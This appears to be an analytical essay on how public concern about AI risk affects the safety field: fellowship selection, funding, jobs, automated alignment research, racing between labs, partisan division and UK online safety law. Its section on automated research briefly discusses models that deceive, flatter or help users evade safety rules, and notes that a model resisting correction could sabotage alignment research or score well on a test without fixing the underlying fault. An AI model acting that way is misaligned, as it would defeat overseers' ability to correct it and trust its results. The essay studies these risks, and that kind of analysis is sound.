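MATS cannot tell strong applicants from weak ones very well. In a review of five cohorts, MATS (2026) found that what it knew about applicants explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings, which is a correlation of at most about 0.5. Mentors rated only the people MATS had accepted, so the correlation across all applicants may be higher. If it were 0.5, and both application scores and ability followed a bell curve, choosing the top 6% of applications would select only about one in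 four of the 6% of applicants who would have done best.

The table compares doubling the applications with doubling the places, on the same assumptions. The last column shows how many standard deviations the average fellow would be above the average applicant. For scale, one standard deviation in men's height is about seven centimetres.

| Change | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate | Average ability of fellows |
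|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% | 1.00 |
| Applications double | 4,406 | 126 | 2.9% | 1.14 |
| Places double | 2,203 | 252 | 11.4% | 0.85 |

Doubling the number of applications would improve the average fellow by 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to about one centimetre in height. This assumes that the new applicants are as able as the old ones, but people who respond to a news story may be less prepared than people who spent a year reading about the subject. If each application takes ten hours, the extra applicants would together spend more than ten working years applying. Doubling the number of places instead would lower the average by about as much but train 126 more people.

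The result of the comparison would change if the best researchers contribute far more than the rest, because one exceptional person among the extra 2,203 applicants might then contribute more than 126 ordinary fellows. But MATS would have to recognise that person, and the low correlation suggests that it often would not.

Rejection can also drive away people whom a campaign has just attracted. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends that programmes direct rejected applicants to other courses and ways to improve their skills. Including these suggestions in a rejection letter takes almost no effort and keeps people interested, but it does not create a place for them.

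### Mentors, money and posts

Interest in AI safety research is growing faster than the number of people doing it. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reports that fellowship applications to MATS, where he works, grow 80% a year, while the number of researchers who go on to do safety work grows only 25%. After three years at those rates, there would be almost six times as many applicants but not quite twice as many working researchers.

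Kidd's figures complicate the usual explanation, a shortage of mentors. Applications from would-be mentors grow faster still, at 2.2-fold a year, and MATS accepted only 27% of them for winter 2026. There seem to be plenty of volunteers, but fewer whom MATS considers good enough to supervise. The shortage of experienced people also affects employers. A small organisation with nobody free to supervise a beginner will hire only people who can already work alone, so beginners can't get the experience they need.

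Fellowship places cost little compared with political campaigns. In autumn 2026, MATS gave each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Over ten weeks that comes to about $30,000, so 126 more fellows would cost almost $4 million, plus housing, meals, travel and staff. Super PACs concerned with AI spent around 20 times as much on congressional races in 2026.

Donors had hundreds of millions of dollars a year to give, but only 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time choosing which AI safety projects to fund. These grantmakers left promising projects unfunded because they lacked time to assess them. Kidd adds that some funders have deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations because they thought fast expansion was risky. A rise in public concern wouldn't directly remove either obstacle, though it might bring in new donors or public money.

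The next limit is the number of jobs. AI safety fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese had found in the whole field a year earlier. His two counts imply that the technical and non-technical fields together grew by about 40% a year. At that rate, they would add roughly 440 posts in a year. Graduates can also replace people who leave the field, and they can go to universities or to organisations that McAleese did not count. Some will return to their studies. Still, unless employers hire much faster than before, many of the new graduates will not find safety jobs.

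This is a reason to doubt that 80% of future fellows will stay in the field, as 80% of past fellows apparently did. Clay found one possible sign that the field is already congested. Of the people he looked up, 11% had gone on to another fellowship, as had 20% of those from ERA, a British programme. Some may have wanted more training, while others may have done so because they could not find a permanent post.

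Rejected applicants might find more openings in other kinds of work. Organisations struggle to hire experienced managers, people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and information security experts. Nearly half of the jobs at frontier AI companies listed on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. A campaign could fill existing posts by reaching mid-career people in these fields. Campaigns aimed at students mostly increase competition for fellowships.

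### The pull of the AI companies

People who learn to make AI systems safe can usually also make them more powerful, and the companies that want more powerful systems have far more money. Clay estimates that about 4.5% of the fellows in his data, or around 30 people, had joined frontier AI companies but were not explicitly on a safety team. He did not establish how many of them worked on capabilities.

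If the figure is right, the loss is small compared with the 80% who stayed. It could still matter if those 30 people were unusually talented, or if the safety teams' work also helps their employers build better products. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some risks and also makes the model easier to sell. Some people drawn to the field by fear of AI have founded AI companies themselves.

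Safety research also competes with capabilities work for people who never apply to a fellowship. A reader of McAleese's count estimated that the number of people working on capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year. At 35%, that number would have grown about 2.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, while the number of technical safety researchers doubled. The ratio of safety researchers to capabilities workers would then have fallen by about a fifth. The estimate is very rough because it relies partly on the total staff of AI companies, many of whom are not researchers.

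Public concern could counter this pull by making capabilities work less respectable, as Grace hoped. But when concern comes with headlines about how powerful AI has become, young programmers may also decide that AI is the most exciting industry to join.

### A larger field or a better one

An influential memo argued in 2022 that AI safety should avoid building a mass movement, because one would lower the quality of research. Kidd disagrees. He thinks fellowships and funders can keep their standards high however many people apply, and that most of the people who could do excellent work have never considered the field. He also points out that frontier AI companies have doubled or tripled in size each year without seeming to fear a drop in quality. Kidd helps to run a training programme and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

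A critic answered that the quality of MATS fellows had already declined, claiming that about half of them could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd called this incorrect and said that mentors' ratings, coding test scores and job placements had all improved. The critic objected that those measures reflect skill in machine learning, which AI companies also pay for. He also did not think the falling acceptance rate proved anything, since it would fall just as much if most new applicants wanted a well-paid job.

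Disagreements about recruiting safety researchers are partly about what those researchers need to know. If the field mainly needs people to run experiments that senior researchers have designed, a talented engineer who has never thought about extinction can contribute. If researchers have not yet found the right questions, the field needs people who care enough about the problem to notice when a popular line of research won't solve it. Public awareness might help with this second need, because someone who has worried about the danger for years is more likely to have thought about it than someone who applied for the stipend. But people learn from headlines that AI is dangerous and very little about why.

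In a young field, nobody knows which ideas will work, so funders may do better to support many different attempts than to wait for a few perfect candidates. This favours a larger field only if the newcomers try different things. A thousand people who all join the three largest research programmes would add less variety than 50 who come from biology, economics or computer security.

### When AI does the research

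In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence that AI systems could do some safety research themselves. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic's model Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI models, including deception, flattery and obeying users who try to get around safety rules. Claude could propose a training method, test it, look at the result and try again.

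For each of the ten failures, Claude found a fix that improved the test scores without making the model less capable. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not used while developing them and on models more than four times as large. The safety gap is the difference between a model's original score and a perfect one. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of this gap and human researchers closed 20%. If a model behaved honestly in 40 of 100 test situations, closing 85% of the gap would raise this to 91, and closing 20% would raise it to 52.

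The comparison makes the machines look better than they are if they had more chances than the researchers to improve their methods. Anthropic reports in its technical paper that the best automated method outperformed "ideas from experienced researchers", but it may not have outperformed those researchers if they had tested and revised their ideas equally often. Anthropic was also studying its own product. Each failure in the study came with a test that produced a score, but researchers do not yet know how to measure some of the dangers that worry them most.

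Many junior researchers run and adjust experiments. If AI systems can do this work faster and more cheaply, 126 more fellows will add less to the field than they would have in 2023. Kidd expects AI to increasingly replace or supplement fellows who mainly run experiments, and thinks mentors may again value an understanding of the wider problem. Fewer entry-level posts would also make it harder to train experienced researchers, who are already scarce.

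People remain necessary wherever a good score could be misleading. If a test for deception never checks whether a model lies about its own mistakes, a thousand automated researchers could raise the score to 100% without reducing that kind of lie, and a person would have to think of looking for it. People also have to check the automated researchers, since a model acting to avoid correction could sabotage research on how to correct it. Anthropic's earlier report *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) identifies overseeing models once they are smarter than people as a central difficulty.

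Automation could make each capable researcher more valuable. A researcher who used to run one experiment a week might direct 50, so her choice of questions would matter much more. The field's output would then depend on good judgement and access to computing power, and the AI companies have most of the computing power. Independent researchers might need money for computing, or a legal right to test frontier models, more than they need additional colleagues.

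Time also limits what new recruits can do. Someone who became worried during the accidents of 2026 and starts a five-year PhD in 2027 will finish in 2032. A security engineer or an experienced machine-learning researcher could be useful within months. If AI keeps improving as fast as Amodei fears, persuading a few hundred such specialists to join would help safety research more than interesting thousands of students.

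## When wider awareness does harm: faster racing, party division and misdirected law

Some of the people who took AI risk most seriously went on to build frontier AI. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

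Warnings about AI can speed up the race to build it because a technology that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful. A listener may conclude that nobody should build it, or that they should build it before someone worse does. Wider awareness could also divide opinion by party, produce laws that miss the largest risk, or use up the public's trust and hope.

### How worry about AI helped to start AI companies

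DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through MIRI's Singularity Summit in 2010. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December.

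Anthropic began in a similar way. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, partly because they wanted to give safety more weight. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had worried about AI since reading Yudkowsky's work, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million.

These events support Altman's claim that worry about AI helped start the companies, but they don't show that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AI. In 2017, for example, Google researchers trying to improve machine translation published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT.

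Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic may have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023) reports that OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 in autumn 2022 when its staff heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then decided to release one quickly. Anthropic had finished a chatbot that summer but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. A race began anyway, and may have begun sooner because Anthropic existed.

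The companies also contributed a lot to safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, which became a standard way to make models follow instructions. Anthropic built one of the largest teams studying what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In McAleese's 2025 count, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI employed about one in seven of the world's technical safety researchers. But the same method of training on human judgements also made ChatGPT pleasant enough that millions of people tried it.

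Whether the companies did more good than harm depends on what would have happened without them. Google had the transformer, money, DeepMind and its own chatbot, LaMDA, which it announced in 2021 but did not open to the public until after ChatGPT's release. Powerful AI would therefore probably have arrived anyway, but perhaps later and with fewer companies competing to release it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI would have arrived in 2036 without these companies, and that safety researchers would have done one unit of useful work a year from 2016, or 20 units in all. If the companies raised the rate to 1.5 units a year but brought the date forward to 2032, the total would be 24. If they brought it forward to 2028, the total would be 18. With these numbers, the companies do more good than harm if they speed up AI by less than six years and eight months. The calculation leaves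 out the years that governments lose for writing laws, and Amodei's argument that some dangers are impossible to study in weak models, which favours the companies.

Nearly all this evidence concerns a small number of founders and donors who had read long arguments about superintelligence. Presenting a detailed argument to a few able people is the best way to recruit researchers, but it is also the kind of outreach most likely to produce another founder. A television advertisement about AI risk reaches far more people, but few of them could start an AI company. By 2026, investors could also see that AI was powerful without being warned about extinction, so new campaigns probably speed up the race less than the early ones did.

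### Governments that want to win

Governments can draw the same conclusion as Altman. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's safety team, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He warned that people might lose control of superintelligence, but he also argued that whoever built it first would gain a decisive military advantage and that the United States had to beat China to it. He then started an investment fund based on his forecasts. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. There is no proof that the commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner.

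Competition with China also gives officials a reason to ignore public concern. If Americans are worried and Chinese officials are not, pressure from voters could slow only the American companies. In Grace's two-player game, a player who puts the chance of destruction at 50% does best by copying her rival. If she knows that her rival thinks the technology is safe and will build regardless, she builds too, even though she is frightened.

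In the game, awareness of the risk also slows a race when both sides have it and each can see that the other does, so a campaign aimed at Chinese scientists and officials might do more than another American poll. American voters could still help by making it safer for a president to negotiate. Many useful rules, such as a duty to report accidents, slow a company so little that China would gain almost nothing from them. The argument from competition is therefore much weaker against rules of that kind than against a halt.

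### How climate change became a party issue

In 1997, roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, public awareness had grown, and the share who said so had risen to about three-quarters among Democrats but fallen to about two-fifths among Republicans.

The division began to widen during a campaign to inform the public. In autumn 1997, Bill Clinton's administration argued for action on climate change before the international negotiations in Kyoto, while industry groups and conservatives argued against it. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate about Global Warming on American Public Opinion*, compared surveys from before and after the debate. Average opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans away from it.

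Later studies also link shifts in public concern to politicians rather than to evidence about the climate. *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010. Concern rose and fell mainly with what members of Congress said and did, and with the economy. Extreme weather had no measurable effect, and new scientific information had very little.

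*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) found that news stories quoted Democratic politicians on climate change more often than Republican sceptics, and that Republican voters became more sceptical after Democratic messages increased. If this is right, people can reject a view simply because the other party has adopted it. Conservative think tanks and fossil fuel companies also contributed to the division, having spent years casting doubt on the science.

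Once voters had divided, Republican politicians had a reason to follow them. Bob Inglis, a congressman from South Carolina, supported a carbon tax and lost his 2010 primary by 71% to 29%, though he had angered Republican voters on other issues too.

### Whether AI will follow

Opinion on AI already seems more divided by party than opinion on climate was in 1997, although the questions are too different for an exact comparison. The parties were 22 percentage points apart in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, but most Republicans still thought the government had done too little.

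Republican politicians also disagree about AI, which makes it harder for voters to learn a party line. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House opposed, won his primary easily, whereas Inglis lost his. According to Broadband Breakfast, Fiefia was one of 203 state legislators from 42 states who signed a June 2026 letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws. He also leads a task force on state AI policy with a Democrat from Vermont.

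The FRONTIER Act will be an early test in Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI and several endorsements from Trump, and that he has tried for years to reconcile regulation with his party's dislike of intervening in business. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

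According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan's rewrite of the bill would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December.

This dispute is about how to regulate AI. It differs from the climate division because both sponsors still say the risk is real, but it could become that kind of division. If the House passed a safety bill with only Democratic votes, and Democrats then campaigned on it while Trump threatened a veto, Republican voters would start to hear about AI safety mainly from the other party. Trahan may get a stronger bill by going ahead alone, but she would risk losing the Republican support that any later bill will need in the Senate.

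### Laws that leave frontier models alone

Even if the parties keep cooperating, they may agree on a law that does little about the largest risk. Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Hawley's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025) names five Republican and seven Democratic sponsors. The bill could protect children, but a developer could comply with it fully and still lose control of an unreleased model.

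Limits on data centres are a partial exception. AI companies need enormous computing power to train frontier models, so a ban across many states could slow them. But a local vote stops construction in only one place. A town also cannot easily tell a data centre that trains frontier models from one that stores hospital records, and it has no control over how companies use the computers they already own.

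*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the hope that narrower worries about AI will lead people to worry about extinction. It says the world is "extremely unlikely" to find an adequate response to superintelligence by accident while thinking about something else. It also warns that there may be too little time to lead people from familiar problems to the danger of extinction.

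Other campaigners reply that a narrow law can be a first step. It creates a regulator with staff and powers to demand information and fine companies, and legislators can later widen its remit. Doing so is much easier than starting from nothing, as the European Parliament found when it added general-purpose models to an existing bill.

### Britain's Online Safety Act as a test

Britain's Online Safety Act began with a harm that anyone could understand. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father campaigned for regulation, and Parliament passed the Act in 2023. It requires online services to assess and reduce the risks to their users. The communications regulator, Ofcom, supervises them and publishes codes of practice that set out how they can comply.

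The rules under the Act have expanded since then without the need for a new Act. On 16 November 2026, a minister put changes to four codes and one new code before Parliament. According to Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the changes recommend that services use technology to find previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse and ban users who share such images.

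Chatbots were harder to add to the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only with its user, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. Ofcom admitted that this limited what it could do about the sexualised images made with Grok, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*. The government needed new legislation to close the gap. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026 (MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026)). It lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the risks of AI services, as Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains.

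Seven months later, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described stronger chatbot rules as something the government planned. By then, 81% of children aged 8 to 17 said they had used a chatbot in the previous six months.

A regulator may also leave powers unused. An Ofcom report found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them came into force. The former minister Jeremy Wright says in an uncorrected transcript from the Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. The law professor Lorna Woods says that Ofcom concentrated on measures the Act names, such as age checks and systems for removing content. Both helped to create the Act, so they have a reason to blame the regulator rather than its design. Wright also suggests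 that new harms may be appearing as fast as Ofcom deals with old ones.

If Woods is right, a general duty to reduce risk would not be enough for frontier AI. A regulator that hesitates to go beyond the wording of a law about social media is unlikely to order an AI company to stop training a model unless Parliament has clearly given it the power to do so.

The Online Safety Act has so far expanded to cover more kinds of harmful content and online service, but not loss of control. When ministers wanted powers over frontier developers in October 2026, they used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead. Their proposed clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The Act may have made ministers more confident about regulating foreign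 technology companies, but concern about cyberattacks explains the clause better.

Almost eight years passed between Molly Russell's death and the start of the duties to protect children. This delay also supports the objection in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*. Campaigners have time to extend a law in this way if dangerous AI is 20 years away, but not if it is three years away.

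Faster action also causes problems. In 2026 the government told companies to find a way to block nude images on children's devices within three months or face legislation, and then prepared the legislation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) complains of "constant and often rushed moving of the goalposts" and warns that scanning images on devices raises problems of privacy and encryption. The firm advises businesses, so it is likely to notice the drawbacks of regulation before the benefits. Still, politicians who compete to announce the toughest rule have little reason to wait until engineers have checked whether it works. Public fear could cause the same problem for frontier AI. Congress might, for instance, copy a computing threshold from an old bill and miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power.

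### Warnings with dates

Jacob Coxon said only that superintelligent AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, but if nothing terrible has happened by 2031, many people may remember his warning as a failed prediction.

The more confidently an expert predicts a disaster that doesn't happen, the more trust the expert should lose. Suppose one expert puts the chance of disaster by 2030 at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. If no disaster occurs, the expert had given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 99%, so a listener who had thought them equally credible should now favour the sceptic only slightly, by 99 to 90. If the expert had said 95%, the odds would be 99 to 5. Careful forecasters would therefore lose little credibility after a decade without disaster if their audience reasoned this way, but most people don't.

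Critics say AI companies have already raised one false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics of later warnings still bring up the episode. But OpenAI had called its decision an experiment, and a company that waits until it is certain of the danger before delaying a release will sometimes act too late.

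Research on natural disasters gives mixed evidence about false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter found that people on the coast of the Carolinas mostly did not base their next evacuation decision on an earlier unnecessary hurricane evacuation. They had seen the terrible damage from other hurricanes, which may have kept the warnings credible. Accidents like the attack on Hugging Face could also keep warnings about AI credible.

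Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing computers that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided the problem had never been serious. If safety rules prevent a disaster in the 2030s, voters may take its absence as evidence that they never needed the rules.

### Does fear make people give up?

Frightening messages usually persuade people a little. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, these messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of a group to about the 61st percentile. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the danger. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear reliably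 backfired.

But most of these studies were about personal health. A person who fears superintelligence can't protect herself by changing her habits, as a smoker can by quitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that people reacted most defensively, for example by denying or avoiding the problem, when a message frightened them strongly and gave them little reason to think they could respond.

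Climate change is a better comparison, because one person can't prevent it either. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 messages on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message about the frightening consequences of climate change increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that paid for tree planting. Fear about AI risk may therefore lead people to post more about it but make them less willing to do something that takes more effort, such as attending a public meeting.

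Fatalism about AI may be most harmful among powerful people. In a 2015 email, Altman assumed that nobody could stop AI and concluded that he should help to build it. An ordinary citizen who gives up does nothing, but a founder, investor or president who decides that superintelligence is inevitable has a reason to race. Campaigners who say that a disaster is nearly certain may reinforce this belief unless they also explain how people could prevent the disaster.

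### Protests that put people off

Desperate people may choose tactics that reduce support for their cause. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff report experiments in which people read about different protests. Extreme actions, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, made readers less likely to identify with the protesters and support their cause. The dilemma is that the same actions attract more press attention.

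A disruptive group can still help its moderate allies. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed British adults before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was small, and the survey had no comparison group of people unaware of the protests, so something else in the news might explain it.

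Violence is more dangerous for a movement. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow estimated that violent Black-led protests in the 1960s moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Nonviolent protests had helped the Democrats. Another attack like the one on Altman's house could give politicians an easy reason to avoid everyone who warns about extinction, including groups that condemn the attack.

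### When each danger is large

| Danger | Larger when | Smaller when |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | The audience can build or fund AI, and expects rivals to go ahead | Rivals share the worry and can check what each other does |
| Party division | Voters hear about the risk mainly from one party | Republicans and Democrats sponsor the same bills |
| Misdirected law | Campaigners stir up concern before anyone has drafted a rule for frontier models | A draft exists and names the powers that a regulator should use |
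| Lost trust | Prominent people confidently predict disaster by a certain date | They give probabilities, and smaller accidents confirm part of the warning |
| Fatalism and desperate protest | People hear that disaster is almost certain | People have a practical demand and some chance of winning it |

Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. A campaign about children and chatbots is unlikely to inspire a new AI company, divide the parties or make anyone despair, but it may well lead to a law that does not cover frontier models. A campaign about extinction seeks the right kind of law, but it emphasises AI's power and depends on people imagining a disaster.

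Rules on disclosure and outside audits avoid most of these problems. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said at the conference Saxena covered that large developers and safety advocates already supported them. Campaigners could ask for these measures without predicting a date or waiting for China. But the developers may accept them because they cost little and rarely stop a company from building anything. A campaign for a halt would increase every danger in the table, because it would have to frighten more people, ask more of both parties and persuade rival governments.
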